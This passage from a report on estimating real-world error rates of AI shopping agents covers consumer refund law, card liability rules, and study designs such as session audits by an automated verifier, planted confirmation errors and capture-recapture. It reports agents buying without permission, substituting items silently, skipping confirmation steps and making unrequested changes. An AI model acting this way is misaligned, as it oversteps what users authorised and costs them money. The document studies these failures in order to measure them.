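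The benchmark results don't include the number of mistakes that became visible only after the agent had placed an order or sent a message. But an agent that misreads a quantity early in a shopping task can easily click "Place order" within the next 17 steps. In the test, the agent could then repair the records itself, but on a real website it would need the shop's cooperation. If the agent hadn't noticed the mistake, the user would have to find it and ask for a refund.

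### When an unwanted purchase counts as authorised

In *How can I get a refund on a product or service*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) advises credit card users to contact the seller first. If that fails, they can ask the card company whether it can reverse the charge (a chargeback). A user whose agent bought something without permission may want to argue that the charge was unauthorised, but US law makes this difficult, and the rules differ between debit and credit cards.

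For debit cards and bank transfers, Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority given.

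If the same rule applies to agents, a user who gives an agent a debit card and tells it to find a shirt but not buy it would have to pay for the shirt if the agent buys it anyway. The user could object that software isn't a "person". The bank could reply that if the agent is only a tool, the user started the transfer through it, so the transfer still wasn't unauthorised. The user might have a better argument if they gave the agent only a login to a shop where the card was saved.

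Geoffrey Fowler was in roughly that position when Operator bought his eggs, but he paid by credit card. Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit. A person has apparent authority when the cardholder's own conduct makes them seem to have permission. Giving Operator the Instacart login might count as such conduct. If Fowler kept the eggs, the card company could also argue that he benefited.

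Regulation Z also lets cardholders challenge billing errors, including charges for goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. They must write to the card company within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. If an agent orders size 43 by mistake and the shop sends size 43, the shop has arguably delivered what was agreed. The user might have a stronger case if they refused the parcel, because the rule also covers goods they did not accept.

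Chargeflow, a company that helps shops contest chargebacks, says in its guide *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) that American regulators have not applied these definitions to AI agents. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, has identified potential gaps in the laws behind both regulations but has not called for immediate new rules.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law adopted by almost every US state, offers another possible remedy. Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made while dealing with another party's "electronic agent" (a program that acts without human review) if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must notify the other party promptly after learning of the error, must not have used or benefited from anything received, and must take reasonable steps to return it.

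This provision fits someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's automated order page, but it fits a shopping agent poorly because the agent, not the individual, made the error. A court could treat the agent as the user's tool and its error as the user's own, but most checkout pages let the buyer review and change the order, which would defeat the claim. The user would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom helps when the other side had no reason to know of the error. Under Section 14 of the same Act, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions.

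### Returning goods in Europe

European law often lets a buyer undo an agent's purchase without settling whether the agent had authority to make it. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, buyers can return most goods bought online within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason. Someone whose agent ordered the wrong shoes can send them back, though they may have to pay for the return. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates, plane tickets or goods made to order, so an agent's most expensive mistakes may fall outside it.

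In November 2026 the European Commission proposed rules specifically for agents that make contracts on consumers' behalf, as part of its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). According to Chargeflow, Article 26 would have users choose, when they first use an agent, whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet certain conditions (such as a price limit), or none. Even users who chose "none" would have to confirm a contract if the agent's provider had a conflict of interest.

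The article doesn't specify who pays for a wrong purchase. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights argues that the proposal as a whole still leaves too much responsibility with users. Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions on the proposal when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog published *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

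According to the consumer group Which?, Britain's competition regulator holds retailers responsible if their own AI agent misleads customers, even if another company designed it. That responsibility doesn't cover a customer's agent misreading a shop. Which? also considers it unclear whether purchases made within an AI platform would be protected by chargebacks or Section 75, a law that can make a credit card company share a seller's liability. Section 75 may not cover an agent's mistake anyway, because it applies only if the seller broke the contract or misrepresented the goods.

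### Who would pay

Banks, card networks and agent providers took different positions during 2026, but most left the loss with the user or the shop. Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks warned consumers to be careful about what they allow shopping agents to do. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that the banks say users may have to pay if an agent they authorised to make purchases misunderstood them. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares the agent to someone the user has lent a credit card to.

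*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) notes that Visa released a framework for agent payments in April. According to Chargeflow, the October edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent payment provider does, as though the cardholder had made the payment. The rules don't specify how a bank should apply this in a dispute. PPC Land reports that Visa is developing dispute rules for agents, but the October edition has no separate procedure for agent disputes.

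In practice, the shop may still lose the money. If a customer accepts that the agent placed the order but says the item is wrong, Chargeflow expects the shop to bear the loss unless it can show that the order matched both its listing and the customer's instructions, which it often doesn't have. If the customer claims fraud instead, the card's issuer typically bears the loss when the agent used a payment token from a card network's agent programme, but the shop usually bears it when the agent typed card details into an ordinary checkout page.

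OpenAI has also tried to avoid bearing these losses. Under the terms of ChatGPT Wallet, according to Chargeflow, OpenAI is not the seller and does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. OpenAI may share its Wallet records, which could help settle a dispute. PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued the opposite at a banking conference in November, saying that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, though this was an opinion rather than a rule.

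American Express has gone furthest towards covering agents' mistakes. In April it announced protection for erroneous purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* cover purchases that differ from an instruction the customer has verified and the agent has sent to the company. The customer must first try to return the item where possible. Eligible customers could then recover the full price and other reasonable charges caused by the error.

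An order for size 43 shoes instead of 42 should qualify for American Express's protection. An instruction to buy the "best" shoes might not, because the company may reject claims that depend on subjective or unverifiable wishes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user asking an agent to order "that fancy carry-on bag I was looking at the other day". A reviewer might be unable to check which bag the user meant. The protection also wouldn't cover an unregistered browser agent that used a saved card at a shop's ordinary checkout. American Express describes the protection as a future service, although Kiplinger wrote in November that the company was already the only card provider to offer such cover.

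Because of these differences, two card companies could receive very different numbers of disputes about equally accurate agents. Users have little reason to file a dispute they expect to lose, but American Express's protection gives those it covers a reason to report the agent's mistake explicitly.

### What refunds and disputes count

People return things for many reasons. Suppose agents place 10,000 shoe orders and get 2% of them wrong. Users return 80% of the wrong pairs and 20% of the correct pairs, perhaps because they don't like the colour. The shop receives 2,120 returns, of which only 160 result from the agents' mistakes. If the error rate doubles to 4%, returns rise only to 2,240. The same increase would occur if the error rate stayed at 2% and users returned about 21.2% of the correct pairs instead of 20%.

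Asking for a reason helps only if the customer knows the reason and states it accurately. Someone who has changed their mind can blame the agent, and someone who gets the wrong size may not realise that the agent chose it.

Chargeback reason codes describe the customer's complaint rather than what the agent did. Chargeflow explains that the same purchase could be coded as fraud if the customer says "I didn't approve this", or as a dispute over the goods if the customer says "this isn't what I asked for". TinyFish's company newsletter, *Market Pulse*, says chargebacks depend only on whether the cardholder authorised the payment. This overlooks the codes for faulty or misdescribed goods, but TinyFish is right that the process doesn't fit cases where an agent books the wrong flight within its spending limit.

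Chargebacks911, another company in the dispute business, predicts that unwanted purchases by agents will create a new category of disputes. Its examples in *Could agentic AI risk more chargebacks for ecommerce businesses?* include an agent renewing a subscription, choosing a different brand or reordering something the customer doesn't need. Both Chargebacks911 and Chargeflow would benefit if shops worried about such disputes, and neither supports its prediction with a measured rate.

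Many errors never lead to a dispute. Users let small overcharges go, and a shop may refund a customer as soon as it hears of a complaint, partly because card networks monitor shops with many disputes. Visa's main threshold in the United States and several other regions is fraud reports and disputes equal to 1.5% of transactions, with at least 1,500 of them in a month. Alert services let shops refund a charge before the complaint becomes a formal chargeback. If more shops adopt them, chargebacks could fall even if agents make as many mistakes as before.

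Errors that involve no payment, such as Muse's message to the buyer waiting at Robb's door, can't produce a refund or a chargeback. In Perplexity's Comet data, purchases and bookings made up less than a tenth of the requests for tasks that change something, even assuming the highest share of goods purchases that the published figures allow.

Disputes also arrive late. Suppose that in January an agent books a July hotel stay for the wrong week, and the user notices only when packing. A March count of January's errors would miss it. By July, the user would also have missed Regulation Z's 60-day deadline, so the error might never become a formal billing dispute. The order confirmation might also be gone, because Visa only requires it to remain available for 120 days.

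### No published rate for agents

As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no public source for the share of agent orders that customers dispute. It advises shops to label agent orders and track them separately, and some shops may do so privately. Card networks are also well placed to count disputed agent orders. Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, gives registered agents special payment tokens, so Mastercard could compare the number of disputes with the number of purchases made using those tokens. This comparison would leave out purchases that agents make with a saved card at an ordinary checkout.

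A shop's total dispute ratio shows little about disputes over agents' orders unless those orders are labeled. Chargeflow gives an invented example of a shop where customers dispute 0.60% of ordinary orders. If agents place 10% of all orders and customers dispute 3% of those, the shop's overall ratio rises to 0.84%. The ratio would also be 0.84% if agents placed 5% of orders and customers disputed 5.4% of those, or if agents placed 20% and customers disputed 1.8%.

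American Express's scheme could eventually provide better figures, because each claim would involve comparing a purchase with a verified instruction. Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* lists mistakes that may arise once agents buy without final approval, including the wrong item, size, colour or seller. American Express could divide the number of claims it accepts by the number of purchases that registered agents make on eligible cards. This would give an approximate minimum error rate for those purchases, since some users would miss a mistake or return the item without making a claim.

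## Study designs that could estimate the rate

Refund and dispute records begin with a complaint, so they miss errors that nobody complained about. Hospitals have the same problem. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011), doctors reviewed 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals and found 498 cases in which care had harmed a patient. Only 18 of these (3.6%) appeared in any complaint, legal claim or incident report.

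A study could randomly sample agents' actions and check each one for errors, whether or not anyone had complained. It could also measure how many errors existing records miss.

### Asking users about a random sample

In a follow-up study, the agent provider lists the state-changing actions its agents completed in a month, including those taken under standing permissions. It picks 1,000 at random and asks the users about them once the results are known, which might be a week after delivery for a shoe order or the day after the stay for a hotel booking. The share of answers that describe an error estimates the rate of realised errors that users can recognise.

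The study should ask separately whether the result was right, whether the user had authorised the action and whether it left anyone worse off. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 people had an agent send an email for them. Most thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 called the lack of a confirmation step the riskiest part of the task. A question about satisfaction with the email would have missed that objection.

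Medical researchers often ask an open question first and specific ones afterwards. *Using novel Canadian resources to improve medication reconciliation at discharge*, the plan for a clinical trial, has interviewers ask patients about any new health problem, then about particular symptoms. It cites evidence that such interviews find an additional 28% of adverse events compared with medical charts. An interviewer asking about an order placed by an agent could start with "How did it turn out?" and then ask about the size, price and delivery date.

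The main bias comes from people who don't answer. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 users reply and 12 of them report errors, a rate of 2%. The true rate is 1.2% if none of the other 400 had an error, and 3.2% if 5% of them did.

Users also can't report errors they haven't noticed. *Reliability and validity of using telephone calls for post-discharge surveillance* tested phone interviews with women in Tanzania after caesarean sections. The interviewers reached 87% of the women who had given a phone number. Clinicians examined some of these women and found 25 infections, but the interviews had detected only 18 of them and missed all three of the deeper ones. A follow-up call could also miss a wrong answer on a clinic's form, and a survey of users wouldn't reach other people whom the agent had harmed.

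### Auditing recorded sessions

An audit can find errors that the user never noticed. Reviewers take a random sample of recorded sessions and compare the user's instruction with what the agent did. The result estimates how often the agent made errors that are visible in the recordings.

Because reading sessions is slow, a provider would probably have a model do some of the work. The automatic grader that Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, called the Universal Verifier, works in five main steps:

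1. It writes scoring criteria from the user's task alone, without access to the session.
2. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It scores the session twice, first from the agent's actions and then with the screenshots, to expose claims that have no evidence behind them.
4. It searches the session for unrequested actions with material side effects that the criteria didn't cover.
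5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The fourth step is necessary because nobody can list every side effect in advance. In the earlier example of the unrequested vehicle part in the cart, the criteria covered only delivery times, and the separate search found the part. The Verifier nearly always marks a session with an unrequested side effect as failed. One typical session, with 47 screenshots, took 65 model calls.

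Rosset and colleagues compared the Verifier's decisions with people's on two sets of sessions. The table includes Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| | Microsoft's 140 sessions | 106 outside sessions, after people saw the Verifier's reasoning | The same 106, before they saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
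| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Failed sessions that the Verifier passed | 1% | 8% | 5% |
| Successful sessions that the Verifier failed | 32% | 31% | 62% |

Before seeing the Verifier's reasoning, people agreed with the Verifier less (kappa 0.39) than they agreed with each other (0.57). After they saw it, their agreement with the Verifier was 0.58. Rosset and colleagues use this second figure to conclude that the Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, since the kappa between two people was 0.53 to 0.57. The reasoning led people to change 34 judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. They may have recognised mistakes they had overlooked, or they may have deferred to the Verifier.

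The Verifier rarely passes a bad session, but it fails many good ones. If 50 of 1,000 sessions went wrong, the Verifier would flag 46 of them and about 295 good ones at the rates in the middle column, so people would still have to read the flagged sessions. These rates are for judging whether the whole task succeeded, and Rosset and colleagues don't report how reliably the Verifier finds side effects.

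An audit of consequential errors also needs categories more specific than "failed". In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the Verifier to sort the errors of Microsoft's small browser agents and of GPT-5.4. The table gives the prevalence of three especially relevant categories on WebTailBench, a set of tasks on live websites.

| Category | Meaning | Three Fara-1.5 models | GPT-5.4 |
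|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised substitution | Replacing an unavailable item without telling the user | 1.4–1.9% | 0.4% |
| Critical point violation | Going past a transaction step without permission | 0.7–3.0% | 0.3% |
| Unsolicited side effect | Making a lasting change or addition that nobody requested | 0.8–1.6% | 0.4% |

A fourth category, wrong values, was far more common, at 26% to 41%, but many of those errors would have been plain task failures. None of the percentages is an error rate for ordinary use. The tests had no real users, and when a Fara-1.5 model asked for help, an automatic reply told it to continue without crossing a critical point. It is also unclear whether the percentages cover all sessions or only those with at least one error, in which case the rates across all sessions would be lower.

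Automated judging can fail even when the judge detects the problem. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic quality check passed all 100 test conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faulty confirmations or carts, but it had no category for such faults and filed 113 under "brand voice". The software that decided whether a conversation passed also never used the judge's scores.

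If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct its count. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of errors the judge flags and a the share of correct actions it flags by mistake. Then:

share flagged = e·s + (1−e)·a

e = (share flagged − a) / (s − a)

A judge's false alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose a judge flags 3% of orders and catches 90% of the wrong ones. If it also flags 1% of the correct orders, the true error rate is about 2.2%. If it flags 2% of them, the true rate is only about 1.1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes daily audits at Pinterest. It shows that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the content it flags breaks no rule.

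To measure s and a, people have to review a random sample of sessions, including some the judge passed. They may have to repeat this for each agent, because *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's accuracy with one agent doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

The main bias in an audit comes from what the recording leaves out, such as a shoe size the user never mentioned or the shop's reply. On the artificial websites that Awadallah and colleagues built, software finds every changed row by comparing the database before and after each session. On a real website, only the site's owner could make that comparison.

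### Planting errors in confirmation prompts

Researchers can measure the detection rate directly by planting errors in the prompts that ask users to approve an action. Users agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen. For example, when the agent is about to order the correct shoes in size 42, the software shows a prompt for size 43 and holds the order whatever the user answers. It records the answer, explains the test and then shows the real prompt. The shop receives nothing until the user approves the correct order.

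Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used a similar method with paid testers, but a shopping study would use people's own purchases. If users reject 200 of 400 planted errors, the detection rate is 50%, give or take about five percentage points. Knowing this rate would make a confirmation log much less ambiguous. In the earlier example of 9,200 prompts and 230 rejections, a detection rate of 45% to 55% implies that between about 4.5% and 5.6% of the actions were wrong, if users never rejected a correct one. The provider would have to check that condition by asking users why they rejected prompts.

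Airports have long used this method. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns or bombs to the images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. But 51 officers who rated 600 of these images judged that about a third contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

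A prompt for 43 pairs of shoes would be an unconvincing planted error. Researchers should base planted errors on mistakes that an audit has found in real sessions, and report the detection rate for each kind of error separately.

Even realistic planted errors probably make users look more careful than they are. People are worse at spotting things that rarely occur, and planting makes errors more common. Users who have agreed to tests may also read prompts more closely. Researchers can reduce both effects by testing many people once each instead of a few people repeatedly. The study still covers only actions that have a prompt, so it excludes purchases made without one, such as Geoffrey Fowler's eggs.

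### Comparing two incomplete lists

Capture–recapture uses the number of errors that appear on both of two lists to estimate how many appear on neither. Biologists developed the method to count wild animals, and *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies a version of it to deaths in the Gaza conflict.

Suppose an audit finds 200 errors among one month's actions and users report 150, with 30 errors on both lists. Users therefore reported 30 of the 200 errors in the audit, or 15%. If they reported 15% of all errors, then their 150 reports imply a total of 1,000:

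200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain only 320 different errors, so about 680 of the estimated 1,000 are on neither. Dividing the estimated total by the number of state-changing actions that month gives the error rate, which would be 1% with 100,000 actions.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on the overlap. A standard adjustment for small samples lowers the total slightly to 978, with a 95% confidence interval of about 700 to 1,260. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* uses the same adjustment to count cases of kidney damage from medicines.

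The calculation also assumes that an error on one list is no more likely than any other error to be on the other list. This assumption often fails because auditors and users both notice obvious errors. Suppose there are 1,000 errors, 200 obvious and 800 subtle.

| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Found by the audit | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Reported by users | 100 | 50 | 150 |
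| On both lists | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Estimate | 200 | 800 | 462 |

The lists are as long as before, but the obvious errors have raised the overlap from 30 to 65. The formula now gives 462, less than half the true number. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) warns that health researchers often underestimate totals for this reason.

Estimating each group separately and adding the results gives the correct total of 1,000 here. In practice, researchers don't know in advance which errors are subtle, but they could group errors by type, such as wrong prices and invented form answers. The problem also disappears if only one list is more likely to include obvious errors, according to *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019).

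The estimate can also be too high. If auditors find mostly departures from written instructions and users report mostly violations of preferences they never wrote down, few errors will be on both lists. False reports also inflate the estimate. If 30 of the 150 user reports describe orders that were actually correct, removing them lowers the estimate from 1,000 to 800. Missed matches between entries for the same error reduce the overlap too, so both lists need a shared identifier, such as an order number.

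Random sampling can make the lists independent. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends choosing people for testing at random after voluntary testing has closed. A provider could similarly wait until users have had time to report errors, then audit a random fifth of the month's actions. If the auditors found every error in that fifth, and there were 200, the estimated total would be 1,000, even without the users' list. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) explains that adding a second list can make such an estimate much more precise. But if the auditors miss subtle errors that users also miss, the estimate will still be too low.

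### How many actions to check

Finding no errors in a random sample of actions only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If 0.3% of actions are wrong, there is about a 5% chance that 1,000 randomly chosen actions will all be right. If an audit of 1,000 actions finds no errors, the upper limit is therefore about 0.3% at 95% confidence. In general, the limit is about three divided by the number of actions checked. Showing that fewer than one action in 10,000 is wrong would take about 30,000 actions without an error.

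If an audit of 1,000 actions finds ten errors, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. A provider comparing two versions of an agent would need to check about 4,700 actions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Most of what an agent does can't cause lasting harm, so sampling randomly from all its tool calls wastes effort. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, people would have to review about 125,000 random calls to find 1,000 irreversible ones. Sorting actions by type first and sampling within each type takes much less work.

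Researchers then need to weight the error rate for each type of action by how often the agent takes that action. Suppose an agent completes 2,000 purchases and sends 8,000 messages, and reviewers check 500 of each. They find ten wrong purchases (2%) and five wrong messages (1%). This implies about 40 wrong purchases and 80 wrong messages overall, a combined rate of 1.2%. Dividing the 15 errors by the 1,000 actions checked would give 1.5%, which is too high because purchases are half of the sample but only a fifth of the agent's actions.

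In Pinterest's more elaborate version, Dobi and colleagues make content with high risk scores more likely to enter the sample, then correct for this in the estimate. Every item keeps some chance of selection because the scores may be wrong. An agent provider should likewise check some actions that its software classifies as harmless, in case one of them was a purchase.

### Who could run these studies

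| Design | Agent provider alone | Researcher with volunteers | What a shop or bank could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | Yes | Yes | Orders the agent failed to report |
| Session audit | Yes | Yes, with volunteers' recordings | The order the shop accepted |
| Planted errors | Yes | Yes, if the researcher controls the prompts | Nothing |
| Capture–recapture | Yes, with an audit and user reports | Only with many volunteers | A list of returns or disputes |

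A provider could run a basic version of every design alone, but it would need help from a shop or bank to confirm what happened after the agent's last click, or to use returns or disputes as one of the two lists. The companies would then have to match their records, which is difficult without a shared reference for each task. In the Dutch study, confidentiality rules stopped the researchers from disclosing the patient records, so they sent hospital staff a questionnaire about each report that might match. A shop could answer similar questions about particular orders without handing over its whole database.

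Outside researchers could use an agent they control. Microsoft has released the Fara-1.5 models for anyone to run, and its MagenticLite interface logs every action. If 200 volunteers each had the agent complete five purchases or messages, the researchers would have 1,000 purchases and messages to check. The result would apply to that agent and those volunteers, who might be more careful than most users. Capture–recapture would rarely work at this scale, because an error rate of 1% would produce only about ten errors.

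All of these studies need privacy protections. Recorded sessions can contain medical details, bank balances and messages from people who never agreed to take part. Researchers should hide whatever they don't need and let volunteers remove sessions before anyone reads them. They should also record how many sessions volunteers remove, because people may be especially likely to withhold an embarrassing mistake. Researchers must get consent before planting errors, and they shouldn't plant them where a delay could do harm, such as when someone is ordering medicine or buying the last seat on a flight.
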